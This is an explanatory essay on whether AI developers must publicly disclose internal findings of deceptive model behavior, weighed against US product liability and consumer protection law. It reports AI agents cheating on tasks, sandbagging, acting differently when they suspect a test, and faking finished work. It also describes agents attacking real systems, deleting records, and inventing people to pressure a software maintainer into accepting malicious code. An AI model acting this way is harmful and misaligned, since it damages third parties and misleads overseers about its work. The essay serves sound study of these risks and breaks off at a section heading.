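# Must AI developers tell the public when their own tests find deceptive or misaligned behavior?

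## What developers find in their own tests, and who learns of it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, monitor them during training and use them internally. They sometimes find that a model has given its operator a false account of what it did, hidden an ability, or cheated on a task and reported success. An internal finding is evidence of a model's behavior that its developer holds from its own tests, training records or in-house use. No single rule determines whether the developer must disclose an internal finding. Product liability, consumer protection and securities law all bear on the question, as do a few recent statutes written for AI developers, and the person entitled to the information may be a buyer, a bystander at risk, a regulator or a shareholder.

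Most of the recent evidence concerns agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running code, editing files or using websites. Their misbehavior can therefore do damage that a wrong answer in a chat window cannot. Researchers describe this misbehavior with words like "lie" and "cheat", often without taking a view on intent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "cheating" for any forbidden or out-of-scope action that serves as a shortcut to a goal, but says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that the label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

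### Reward hacking, sandbagging and scheming

Reward hacking means that a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task as meant. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of these tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

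OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Faisal puts an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Differences this large suggest that the cheating rate depends a good deal on how a developer trains its model. AISI reached the same view from its own tests, in which more capable models did not cheat more.

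Sandbagging means that a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, put 24 models through 904 staged scenarios, including some that tested for sandbagging. Another AI model scored each performance from 1 to 5, and human raters checked a sample of the scores. On sandbagging, the models scored so near the top of the scale that the test barely distinguished between them. Petrova and Burden say this could mean that current models behave well here or that the scenarios need more work. Sandbagging in particular is also hard to detect because a model that underperforms skilfully looks just like one that lacks the ability being tested.

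Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran sandbagging tests on a recent OpenAI model. Forkast reported that in one of these tests the model tried to work out what the testers wanted to measure and adjust its behavior accordingly, but that its guess was entirely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it did this. That figure measures how often the model's attempts to game the test failed, not how often it sandbags.

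Scheming is the most serious of these behaviors and the hardest to identify. A scheming model pursues an aim its developer or user did not give it and hides that it is doing so. In case studies from 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed agents in simulated high-stakes jobs, where some covertly changed code and some mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. Case studies show that a behavior can occur, but for a count of how often it does, one has to rely on an accident.

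In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two versions of a hacking exercise in which an agent must find a hidden piece of data inside a simulated network. As was normal for such tests, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its *Incident Report* lists 10 runs, out of 122 with seven models, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, though most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless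 when someone challenged them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Whether this was scheming depends on the definition. The concealment is clear, but AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the exercise it had been set, and that the deception was a by-product. The case qualifies under a loose definition that counts attacking strangers as an aim of the model's own, but not under a strict one that requires an aim nobody gave the model. A developer that promised to disclose "scheming" could therefore leave out such an event in good faith.

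### Where a finding comes from

A provoked finding is misbehavior seen only in a test built to bring it out. Lynch and colleagues' simulated jobs produce such findings, as do Petrova and Burden's scenarios, which deliberately put a model under conflicting instructions and mounting pressure. AISI's July incident is different because the exercise was designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception, though AISI concedes that its set-up helped make the behavior possible.

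Training and in-house use also produce evidence that outsiders cannot see unless the developer shares it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses some of this evidence for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic checks its training tasks in advance for loopholes that would reward cheating. The update acknowledges that the check missed some, that Anthropic observed reward hacking during the model's training, and that it believed it had reduced the effects without eliminating them. At the time, Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily for coding and other autonomous work, while only a small group of customers had access.

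A developer can hold such records without having read them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering material for an outside investigator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

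The remaining source is products in customers' hands, which outsiders can study as well as the developer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 working sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. An AI judge checked the sessions for overselling, where the agent presents its work as more complete or better checked than it is, and for evading review, where the agent weakens the review of its work without permission. In a public collection of sessions, the judge found severe overselling in 1.8% and severe evasion of review in 1.9%. In one session the agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it could not convert. Among Transluce's own sessions the rates were 0.1% and zero, so the behavior varies a great deal with who uses the agent and for what.

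User complaints are more plentiful but less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild, under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has gathered 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Nobody has verified the reports, and an automated classifier rated 121 of them as severe. They are useful to developers mainly for corroborating test findings, since behavior that might look like a product of the test setup is harder to dismiss once customers describe it too.

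### Why a test rate may not predict use

A model that cheated in 5% of its developer's test runs could cheat in a higher or lower percentage of customers' tasks.

Instructions alone can change the measured cheating rate several-fold. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records one by one. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the mildest wording and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant failure. For four of the models, a warning raised the rate. Teammates' behavior also affects the rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 33% cheated when they could see no teammates' work and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Each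 of these rates depends on the test conditions, and a customer's conditions will be different.

The amount of cheating found also depends on how hard the tester looks. Kouremetis points out that an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one well-known hacking benchmark. AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and The Decoder, in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, gives the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. Asking the models did not help much, because they often failed to acknowledge an attempt and described it as wrong less than half the time.

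The most awkward difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being evaluated and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. At Anthropic, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase rewards. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model cheated significantly less on an impossible coding task when the researchers presented the task as a test for cheating. This evidence suggests that tests understate how much models misbehave.

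A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also do things it would refuse to do to real people. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its July incidents as a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic hesitates to apply the 30% figure to the real world. But a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation doesn't reliably excuse its behavior. Mythos 5 had said repeatedly during the original incident that nothing around it was real, and when Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs of reality, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the AISI incident, iTnews noted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5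 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the software site was probably real but still seems to have thought the people on it were part of the exercise.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly et al. (2026) describe a better test format. None of the tested models could reliably tell its records apart from real use, although Souly et al. still list test awareness as a limitation. However, drawing on tests of unreleased models, AISI concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

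For these reasons, a developer can honestly say that a test result may mean little for customers, but it can't justify dismissing the result entirely, because the test may have understated the danger.

### What developers publish by choice

Developers usually report these findings in a system card, a document published with a model that gives test results and describes safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report, which covers its models together and argues for an overall level of risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released a trial version in October 2025, along with a review by METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August edition ran to 186 pages and that editions come out every three to six months.

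Some of what these documents contain reflects badly on their publisher. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and according to thezvi, it also decided in retrospect that "low" had been the right estimate for February. It disclosed that it had trained a production model directly on misaligned behavior. In its later assessment of the hacking incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also took back part of its first account, which had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models. Thezvi, a critical reader of these reports, observes that Anthropic revealed much of the August material without having to, and gives it credit on the assumption that it is not silently leaving out the worst.

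That assumption is hard for outsiders to test. Anthropic removes passages from the public versions of its reports that it judges would aid misuse or expose commercially sensitive information, and it chooses who sees the full text. The company's oversight trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it did not.

Developers also decide when to publish. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic promised that a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work would follow shortly after the launch. The *Sabotage Risk Report* came out on February 11, 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The delay was short and announced in advance, and the report found the risk very low. But the first customers chose the model without seeing the report, and nothing in a voluntary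 scheme would have stopped the company from taking six months. If a model never goes on sale, its developer may have no occasion to publish a system card. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of its strongest model, known only as Model 2, which the company had no plan to release. The public learned of that model through a risk report.

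Those directly affected tend to hear first. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, before publishing its account, and worked with GitHub to notify the users involved. Anthropic likewise notified the parties its models had attacked before telling the public. Openness came with some disruption for AISI. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests and could resume most of its work only at the end of September.

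### Four cases

The facts of real incidents are disputed, so it helps to apply each body of law to the same few invented facts.

In Case A, a model lies to its operator in 12 of 1,000 runs of a staged test, but the developer has never seen it do so in ordinary use. This finding is provoked and rare. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate under the test conditions is about 0.7% to 2.1%. The result doesn't establish how often the model lies in ordinary use.

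In Case B, a coding agent already sold to customers fakes finished work in 4 of 100 hard tasks. The sample is small, and the same calculation gives a range of about 1.6% to 9.8%. But the tasks resemble what customers pay for, and in Zhang's sessions agents oversold their work to real users.

In Case C, a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous skills, such as how much it could help someone planning a cyberattack. The developer has published a safety rating based on the result. Once it discovers the sandbagging, it knows the rating is unreliable but not what the right rating would be.

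In Case D, an unreleased model leaves its test environment and damages another company's systems. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July 2026, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's incidents are similar, except that a configuration error had left the models with internet access. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, and in another, an internal research model got into outside accounts.

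### The argument for a duty

The case that developers must tell the public can be put as an argument with five premises. Anyone who rejects one of them need not accept the conclusion, although a narrower duty may still hold, or a different argument may support a similar conclusion.

1. *The developer knows.* In case B it has counted the failures. In case C it knows only that a measurement went wrong. And the January incident sat in Anthropic's records for about seven months before anyone there identified it, which raises the question of whether an unread transcript counts as knowledge.

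2. *What it knows is a defect in something sold.* Case D fails here on its face, because nobody has bought the model. Case A is arguable: a lie that appears only under staged pressure may be a flaw in the product or an effect of the staging.

3. *The defect is material.* Materiality is the degree of importance to a reasonable buyer or investor at which the law begins to care about a fact. A programmer choosing between coding agents would presumably want to hear about faked work in 4% of hard tasks. It is less obvious that anyone would change a purchase over case A.

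4. *The law requires the developer to speak.* Knowledge of a serious flaw does not create this obligation by itself. There has to be a duty to disclose, that is, a legal obligation to tell a buyer or investor a fact unasked, or some other rule that makes silence unlawful.

5. *It must speak to the public.* A developer might satisfy the law with a letter to its customers, a warning to the company whose systems are in danger, or a confidential filing under an incident-reporting statute, and the rest of the world would be none the wiser.

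## When a test finding counts as a known material defect

Three premises of that argument concern the finding itself: the developer knows of it, it reveals a defect in something sold, and the defect is material. A finding that meets all three counts as a known material defect, meaning a flaw in a product that the seller knows of and that would matter to a reasonable buyer's decision. US courts have worked out most of the relevant rules in lawsuits over boat motors, cars and computer chips. Many of these rulings come from the opening stage of a case, where the judge assumes the buyers' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a claim, so they are a better guide to what a buyer has to allege than to how a trial would end.

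### Which flaws are defects

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US injury law that many courts follow, recognizes defects in manufacture, in design, and in instructions or warnings. According to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.

A car with a missing bolt has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its design drawings, but a language model has no such drawings. Developers train it instead of writing its behavior line by line, and every customer uses the same weights, the numbers that training produces. If the weights are the design, every copy conforms to it and none has a manufacturing defect. If the design is the developer's description of how the model should behave, the coding agent in case B departs from it whenever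 it fakes a result, and careful training is no defense. The second reading would make developers liable for almost any bad output that caused damage, so courts will probably prefer to treat the behavior as a possible design defect.

The older of the two main tests for a defective design depends on consumer expectations. It lets a jury find a defect if the product did not perform as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended and reasonably foreseeable use (FindLaw, *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*). The Third Restatement dropped it as an independent standard. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have eliminated or restricted it, and that critics call it vague and easy for juries to misuse.

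This test suits case B where courts still use it. People who buy a coding agent expect it to fail at some tasks, but they probably don't expect it to report work that it never did. Their expectations may be too high because, as Rane writes in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, people readily attribute human qualities to AI systems and cannot predict by instinct how those systems will misbehave. EU product liability law and the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also use expectations, measuring a product against the safety that people are entitled to expect, which may be more than they actually expect. But these laws concern safety, and most faked coding work doesn't endanger anyone.

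Under the newer test, courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, usually by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. For a coding agent, the alternative might be different training, an independent check of its work, or stricter standing instructions. Instructions are the easiest to change, but in Kouremetis's experiment eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Rival products are better evidence that a developer could have done more. Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, close to the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer whose agent cheated far more on the same tasks would have to explain what offsetting benefit its customers received.

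These injury-law tests apply to harm to people or property. A buyer who has lost only time or money must usually rely on consumer protection law or on the implied warranty, a seller's unwritten promise that its goods are fit for ordinary use. The warranty is easy for a seller to satisfy. In *Diana Hauck v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied California's standard to processors with a security weakness. Under that standard, a seller breaches the warranty only if its goods lack "even the most basic degree of fitness for ordinary use". The processors passed, and an agent that fakes 4 hard tasks in 100 almost certainly would too.

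Some buyers could not use the warranty. The Ninth Circuit's *Andre Wong, et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc., et al* (2024) lists seven states, California among them, that generally require a direct contract between buyer and manufacturer when the only loss is economic. A customer who subscribes to a model from its developer has such a contract, but one who gets the same model inside another company's coding tool may not.

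Case C fits none of these tests well, because a model that hides a dangerous skill may serve its buyers perfectly. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, proposes borrowing a concept from vehicle-emissions law. A defeat device is a component that detects an emissions test and changes how the engine runs, as Volkswagen's diesel software did. Ferrara's version for AI has three conditions. Some property of the input distinguishes tests from real use, the model's behavior changes with that property without anyone declaring it, and the change improves the result on the test's stated criterion:

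E_test[φ(M)] − E_use[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0

Here M is the model, φ is the stated criterion, E is the average over tests or over real use, and Δ is the size of the favorable gap. A sandbagging model qualifies because a low score on a test of dangerous skills counts as a pass. It doesn't matter whether the developer installed the mechanism or training produced it by accident.

On this view, the flaw in case C is the gap itself, whatever the model's true skill. Emissions law expressly prohibits defeat devices. Ferrara proposes extending the concept to AI, which is an attractive way to describe the problem but is not existing law. The concept also doesn't cover case A, in which the model behaved worse in the test than anyone has seen it behave in use.

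### When every model has the flaw

The best objection to calling case B's behavior a defect is that every coding agent does it. All the models AISI tested tried to cheat unprompted. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs per model. Under Kouremetis's mildest instructions, all but one of the 22 models cheated.

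Courts have been receptive to this kind of objection. Buyers of Yamaha outboard motors complained that a design flaw corroded the exhaust system after 500 to 700 hours of use, in motors that should have lasted at least 2,000. In *Williams v. Yamaha Motor Corp*, Judge Smith (2017) ruled against them for the Ninth Circuit, reasoning that all outboard motors corrode eventually, so if early corrosion were an unreasonable safety hazard, buyers could claim that every Yamaha motor becomes one in time. Similarly, AMD's weakness in the processor case came from design features that all major manufacturers used. The Ninth Circuit held that the buyers had not plausibly alleged that a theoretical risk, which no attacker had yet exploited, outweighed the design's benefits.

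But these decisions leave open whether a shared flaw can be a defect. The Yamaha buyers lost because they could not show a safety hazard. Smith decided in their favor on whether Yamaha had known of the defect before the sale, and stressed that the two issues were separate. In the AMD case, nobody alleged that an attack had succeeded, whereas in case B the faked work is part of what customers pay for.

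It also matters why the flaw is common. If a developer's training largely determines how often its model cheats, as the spread in Gray Swan's results suggests, the more sensible view is that an excessive rate of cheating can be a defect, though a tendency to cheat is not a defect in itself. In the same way, brake pads that wear out in a month are defective even though all brake pads wear out.

Case B's result depends on the choice of baseline. Its 4% rate is close to Gray Swan's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. InternetUA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, so a rate of about 4% was better than most of the field on those tasks. The comparison is rough because case B's hard tasks are not Gray Swan's tasks. Case B's agent might look good compared with the average agent but be defective compared with the best available agent or with what an ordinary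 buyer expects. Under the Restatement, a product is judged as of the time of sale, so a rate that was normal when one customer subscribed could be a defect for one who subscribes after rivals have improved.

### What the developer knew, and when

A company has actual knowledge of a defect when someone there is aware of it. It has constructive knowledge when a court treats it as aware because reasonable care would have revealed the defect. Claims that a seller concealed a defect usually require actual knowledge, and Smith's opinion lists the manufacturer's knowledge of the defect at the time of sale as an element of such claims.

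General principles of US agency law treat a company as knowing what an employee learns at work if the fact matters to that employee's duties. A developer therefore probably counts as knowing what its deception-testing team finds, even if the sales staff never hear of it. A buyer still has to show that the team had the information. The Yamaha buyers described how customer complaints reached a private database and named the manager who reviewed them.

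Buyers who rely on pre-release tests have done less well. In the Honda case, owners of Civics with failing air conditioning argued that the company's own testing must have revealed the problem before the cars went on sale. The Ninth Circuit found this too general to support an inference that Honda knew. The owners were guessing at what the tests had shown. A buyer who obtained an AI developer's test log would be in a much stronger position, since the log would give the date, the number of runs and the exact behavior. But the log is hard to obtain. If the developer published the result before the sale, the buyer will find it hard to argue that the developer hid anything, and if it did not, the buyer may need a leak or a later report to start a lawsuit.

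Complaints have been more useful because customers know what they reported. The Yamaha buyers alleged that individual supervisors had each handled 40 or 50 complaints or more, and that the company had created a department of about two dozen people to deal with them. Smith contrasted this with an earlier case against Hewlett-Packard that involved 14 complaints, 12 of them undated. Courts have also discounted complaints posted on websites unrelated to the manufacturer. That would weaken much of the collection in Reward Hacking in the Wild, which draws on sites such as Hacker News. But the collection also includes reports from GitHub, where many developers run their own bug-report pages, so complaints filed there go straight to the company.

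The company must also know of the specific defect. AMD knew of some weaknesses created by its design choices, but the buyers could not plausibly allege that it knew of the one in their complaint before June 2017, and the California buyers had bought their processors by then. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows in general that agents cheat does not yet know that its own agent fakes finished work.

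#### Ambiguous results and unread records

A developer could object that a test result is only an estimate and that an estimate is not knowledge. NIST gives a similar warning about its counts of cheating, which it describes as detections by its current analysis tool and not as absolute claims about any model. The Honda decision gives the objection some legal support. Honda was investigating an air conditioning problem in certain Civics by mid-2017, but the court held that the early stages of investigating what might be an isolated problem did not amount to knowledge.

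This objection works for a day-old result that nobody has checked, but it is less convincing once someone has read the records and confirmed what happened. In case B the developer may not know the true rate, but it knows that its agent faked 4 of 100 tasks, and it can tell a buyer that. A company's response can also show that it took a problem seriously. Smith reasoned that Yamaha would not have set up a dedicated department if it had considered the number of complaints normal. Likewise, a developer that had retrained its agent to stop faking work, or had built a monitor to catch it, could hardly say later that it had dismissed the four fakes as noise.

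Records that nobody has read are a harder case. Until someone at Anthropic identified the January incident in its files, the company had at most constructive knowledge of it, meaning that it should have known. Rane wants courts to ask both whether an AI system's creators knew of a danger and whether they should have known, because creators can study a system's tendencies and ordinary users cannot. Rane also warns of willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding a fact to be able to deny knowing it. Asking what creators should have known fits injury law, where the same question often counts for manufacturers. It would be a bigger change for claims of concealment, since it is odd to accuse a company of concealing something that nobody there had noticed.

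A buyer pays for a boat motor once, so what the manufacturer learns afterward cannot show that it hid a known defect at the sale. That knowledge may still create a duty to warn or to offer a remedy. The timing is less clear for an AI subscription, because a customer who pays monthly arguably buys again each month. A finding made in March would then come before the April sale.

### Provoked findings as evidence

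Case A's result proves that the model can lie to its operator under the staged conditions. It is also strong evidence of what the developer knew, because the developer wrote the test and counted the 12 lies. But it is much weaker evidence of a defect in the product that customers use.

A test result can matter even if the test was staged. Crash tests are staged, but they are still evidence of how safe a car is because engineers match the speed and angle to collisions that happen on roads. US courts apply a related rule to experiments. A party that offers one to show how an event happened generally has to prove that the conditions were substantially similar. Many tests for deception have no such link to ordinary use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, a situation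 few customers will ever create.

The developer in case A could connect the test to customers' use of the product by searching their sessions, where it has permission, for situations like the staged one. If such situations are common, the test result is relevant to the product. If the model also lied in some of them, its lying is not limited to situations staged to provoke it. Until someone checks, a court would have good reason to treat case A only as evidence of a possible defect.

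Developers have reason not to dismiss staged tests too quickly, because they rely on similar tests to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A company that cites 988 honest runs out of 1,000 as a sign of good behavior cannot easily claim that the other 12 are meaningless.

### What matters to a buyer

Under consumer law, a fact is generally material if a reasonable consumer would consider it important in deciding what to do. This includes a fact that would have led the consumer to pay less, even if they would still have bought the product. In *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (Northern District of California, 2025), buyers alleged that Intel had known since 2018 of a security weakness in its processors, and that they would have paid less or bought something else if they had known. The judge had already accepted that this was enough to allege materiality, and dismissed their California claims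 for other reasons. The Ninth Circuit likewise acknowledged in *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023) that a processor's security may well be material to consumers, although the buyers lost. Materiality is often the easiest of the three premises to establish, but it does not by itself oblige a seller to disclose the fact.

#### Case B in numbers

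Suppose a programmer gives case B's agent 200 hard tasks a year. At a rate of 4%, the agent would fake about eight of them on average. The number would vary by chance from about 3 to 14 in most years, and a year with none would be extremely unlikely. The 4% rate is itself an estimate, and its confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8% corresponds to an average of about 3 to 20 faked results a year.

How much harm this does depends on how much of the missing work the programmer notices. Finished software would lack four pieces of work a year if the programmer caught half of them, and fewer than one if the programmer caught nine out of ten. But catching them takes time, and whether that time is well spent depends on the rate.

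The figures in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose that a check takes 15 minutes per task and catches 90% of faked results, that a caught fake takes one hour to fix, and that an uncaught one wastes 20 hours. For simplicity, assume that a programmer who does not check catches no fakes.

| Rate of faked results | Faked results a year | Hours lost without checking | Hours lost when checking every task |
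|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6 | 32 | 55 |
| 1.6% | 3.2 | 64 | 59 |
| 4.0% | 8 | 160 | 73 |
| 9.8% | 19.6 | 392 | 107 |

Checking is worthwhile when the rate p exceeds k / (c(b − a)), where k is the time a check takes, c is the share of fakes it catches, b is the time lost to an uncaught fake and a is the time lost to a caught one. With these figures the threshold is 0.25 / (0.9 × 19), or about 1.5%. A programmer who believes the agent fakes 0.8% of hard tasks should not check every one. If the rate is 4%, checking every one would save the same programmer 87 hours a year. Case B's whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, though its lower end is close to it. Different figures would change the threshold, but a fact that can change how a reasonable customer uses a product, and what the product is worth to that customer, is a strong candidate for being material.

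The real stakes probably vary widely. Reward Hacking in the Wild's classifier rated 40.7% of the collected incidents as negligible, 38.1% as minor, and 17.1% as damage with a real cost to recover from. The incidents are unverified complaints about many kinds of misbehavior, so the ratings suggest only that most incidents do little harm and a minority do a lot. Faked results may also cluster. In Vaid's simulated networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A customer who runs agents in teams could therefore have far more than eight faked results in a bad year and very few in a good one.

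The developer's strongest reply is that buyers already know AI agents are unreliable. In the AMD case, the Ninth Circuit thought reasonable consumers would not believe their devices were completely immune to new security threats. It rejected one buyer's claim partly because the weakness had been widely publicized before he bought his processor. If an independent tracker has already published a similar cheating rate for case B's agent, the developer's own figure may add little. The reply is weaker without such publicity. A programmer who knows that agents make mistakes still doesn't know whether the rate is 0.8% or 4%, and the calculation depends on that difference. Most people who expect mistakes also don't expect the agent to report the missing work as done.

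#### Case A in numbers

The same calculation for case A requires the share of a customer's tasks that resemble the staged situation, which nobody knows. If s is this share, and the model lies in 1.2% of those tasks and never otherwise, the expected number of lies in a year of 200 tasks is 200 × s × 0.012. That is 2.4 lies a year if every task resembles the test, but only 0.024 a year, or one lie in about 42 years, if one task in a hundred does. Because the rate in use is so uncertain, a reasonable buyer would have little idea what to do with the finding, except perhaps where a single lie could be disastrous.

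If a developer had a million customers who each ran 200 tasks a year, even the lower figure would mean about 24,000 lies annually. Behavior can be too rare to change any one buyer's decision and still affect many people. Consumer materiality doesn't capture this well because it depends on the decision of a single reasonable buyer. Rules that protect the public may fit better.

### Models that nobody has bought

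In case D there is no defective product, even if the finding is certain and alarming. The Restatement applies to sellers and other distributors of products, and it judges a product at the time of sale or distribution. The company whose systems the model damaged may have a claim for its losses, but not as a deceived buyer, because it is not a customer and never relied on what the developer said about the model. Giving a small group of customers a preview of a model would probably count as distribution, so "unreleased" has to mean that no outsider has received it.

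The finding could still reveal a defect in a related model that is on sale. In a comparable case, Ford began making vehicles with panoramic sunroofs in 2007 and soon received complaints that the glass was shattering spontaneously, according to Winston & Strawn's *Ninth Circuit Shatters Summary Judgment Order in Sunroof Defect Suit* (2021). Ford later added such sunroofs to other models, including the Escape, starting with the 2013 model year. The Ninth Circuit's *Jacob Beaty v. Ford Motor Company* (2021) held that complaints to Ford and to the federal road safety agency before the sale raised a genuine issue for trial over whether Ford had known about the problem.

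Two AI models from the same developer may share their initial training, or the later training tasks that taught one of them to cheat. If the developer in case D traces the escape to a loophole in a training task, and it used the same task to train a model now on sale, the finding is good evidence about that model too. If it knows only that it made both models, the AMD decision suggests that the finding doesn't establish knowledge of a flaw in the model on sale, because general awareness of related weaknesses was not knowledge of the specific one. Related models can behave quite differently, as Anthropic's replay of its hacking incident showed. The developer can most reliably check whether the model on sale shares the flaw by running the same scenario on it, which would produce a finding about a product that customers have bought.

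## When staying silent misleads a buyer

A company can know of a material defect in something it sells and still have no legal duty to mention it. In *Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942), a buyer alleged that the bank had sold him a house it knew was infested with termites. The highest court of Massachusetts ruled for the bank, which had not lied or hindered an inspection. The court reasoned that if silence alone made the bank liable, every seller would have to reveal every hidden flaw that lowered a thing's value, and every buyer would have to reveal every hidden virtue.

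Most states now require people who sell houses to disclose more, but sellers of most other goods and services may still keep quiet unless an exception applies. The exceptions come mainly from consumer protection law, and they differ in how serious the hidden fact must be and which buyers can rely on them.

### Deception and unfairness under federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce it, so customers cannot sue under it.

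Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably under the circumstances and the misleading effect is material. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered a loss. The practices the FTC listed as deceptive include selling hazardous or systematically defective products without adequate disclosure.

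The FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), a decision about farm tractors, gives the fullest account of how these elements apply to silence. It recognizes two ways in which an omission can deceive. One is a half-truth, a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. The other is silence that implies something false. Offering goods for sale implies that they are reasonably fit for their intended use. For example, buyers assume that any car can go at least 55 miles an hour, so the seller of an economy car that could reach only 35 would have to tell them.

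A pure omission means saying nothing about a fact, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. The buyer may hold a mistaken belief, but the seller did nothing to create it. The FTC does not treat pure omissions as deceptive. It reasoned that buyers can be wrong about almost anything, including the sodium content of canned beans and the canner's policy on trade with Chile, and that no advertisement could correct every mistake. Pure omissions also usually do not reflect a deliberate act by the seller, so the agency cannot presume that requiring disclosure would do more good than harm.

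A pure omission can still be unfair. Under a test that the FTC announced in 1980 and Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Unfairness is harder to prove than deception because the agency has to weigh the harm from silence against the burden of disclosure.

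### International Harvester's tractors

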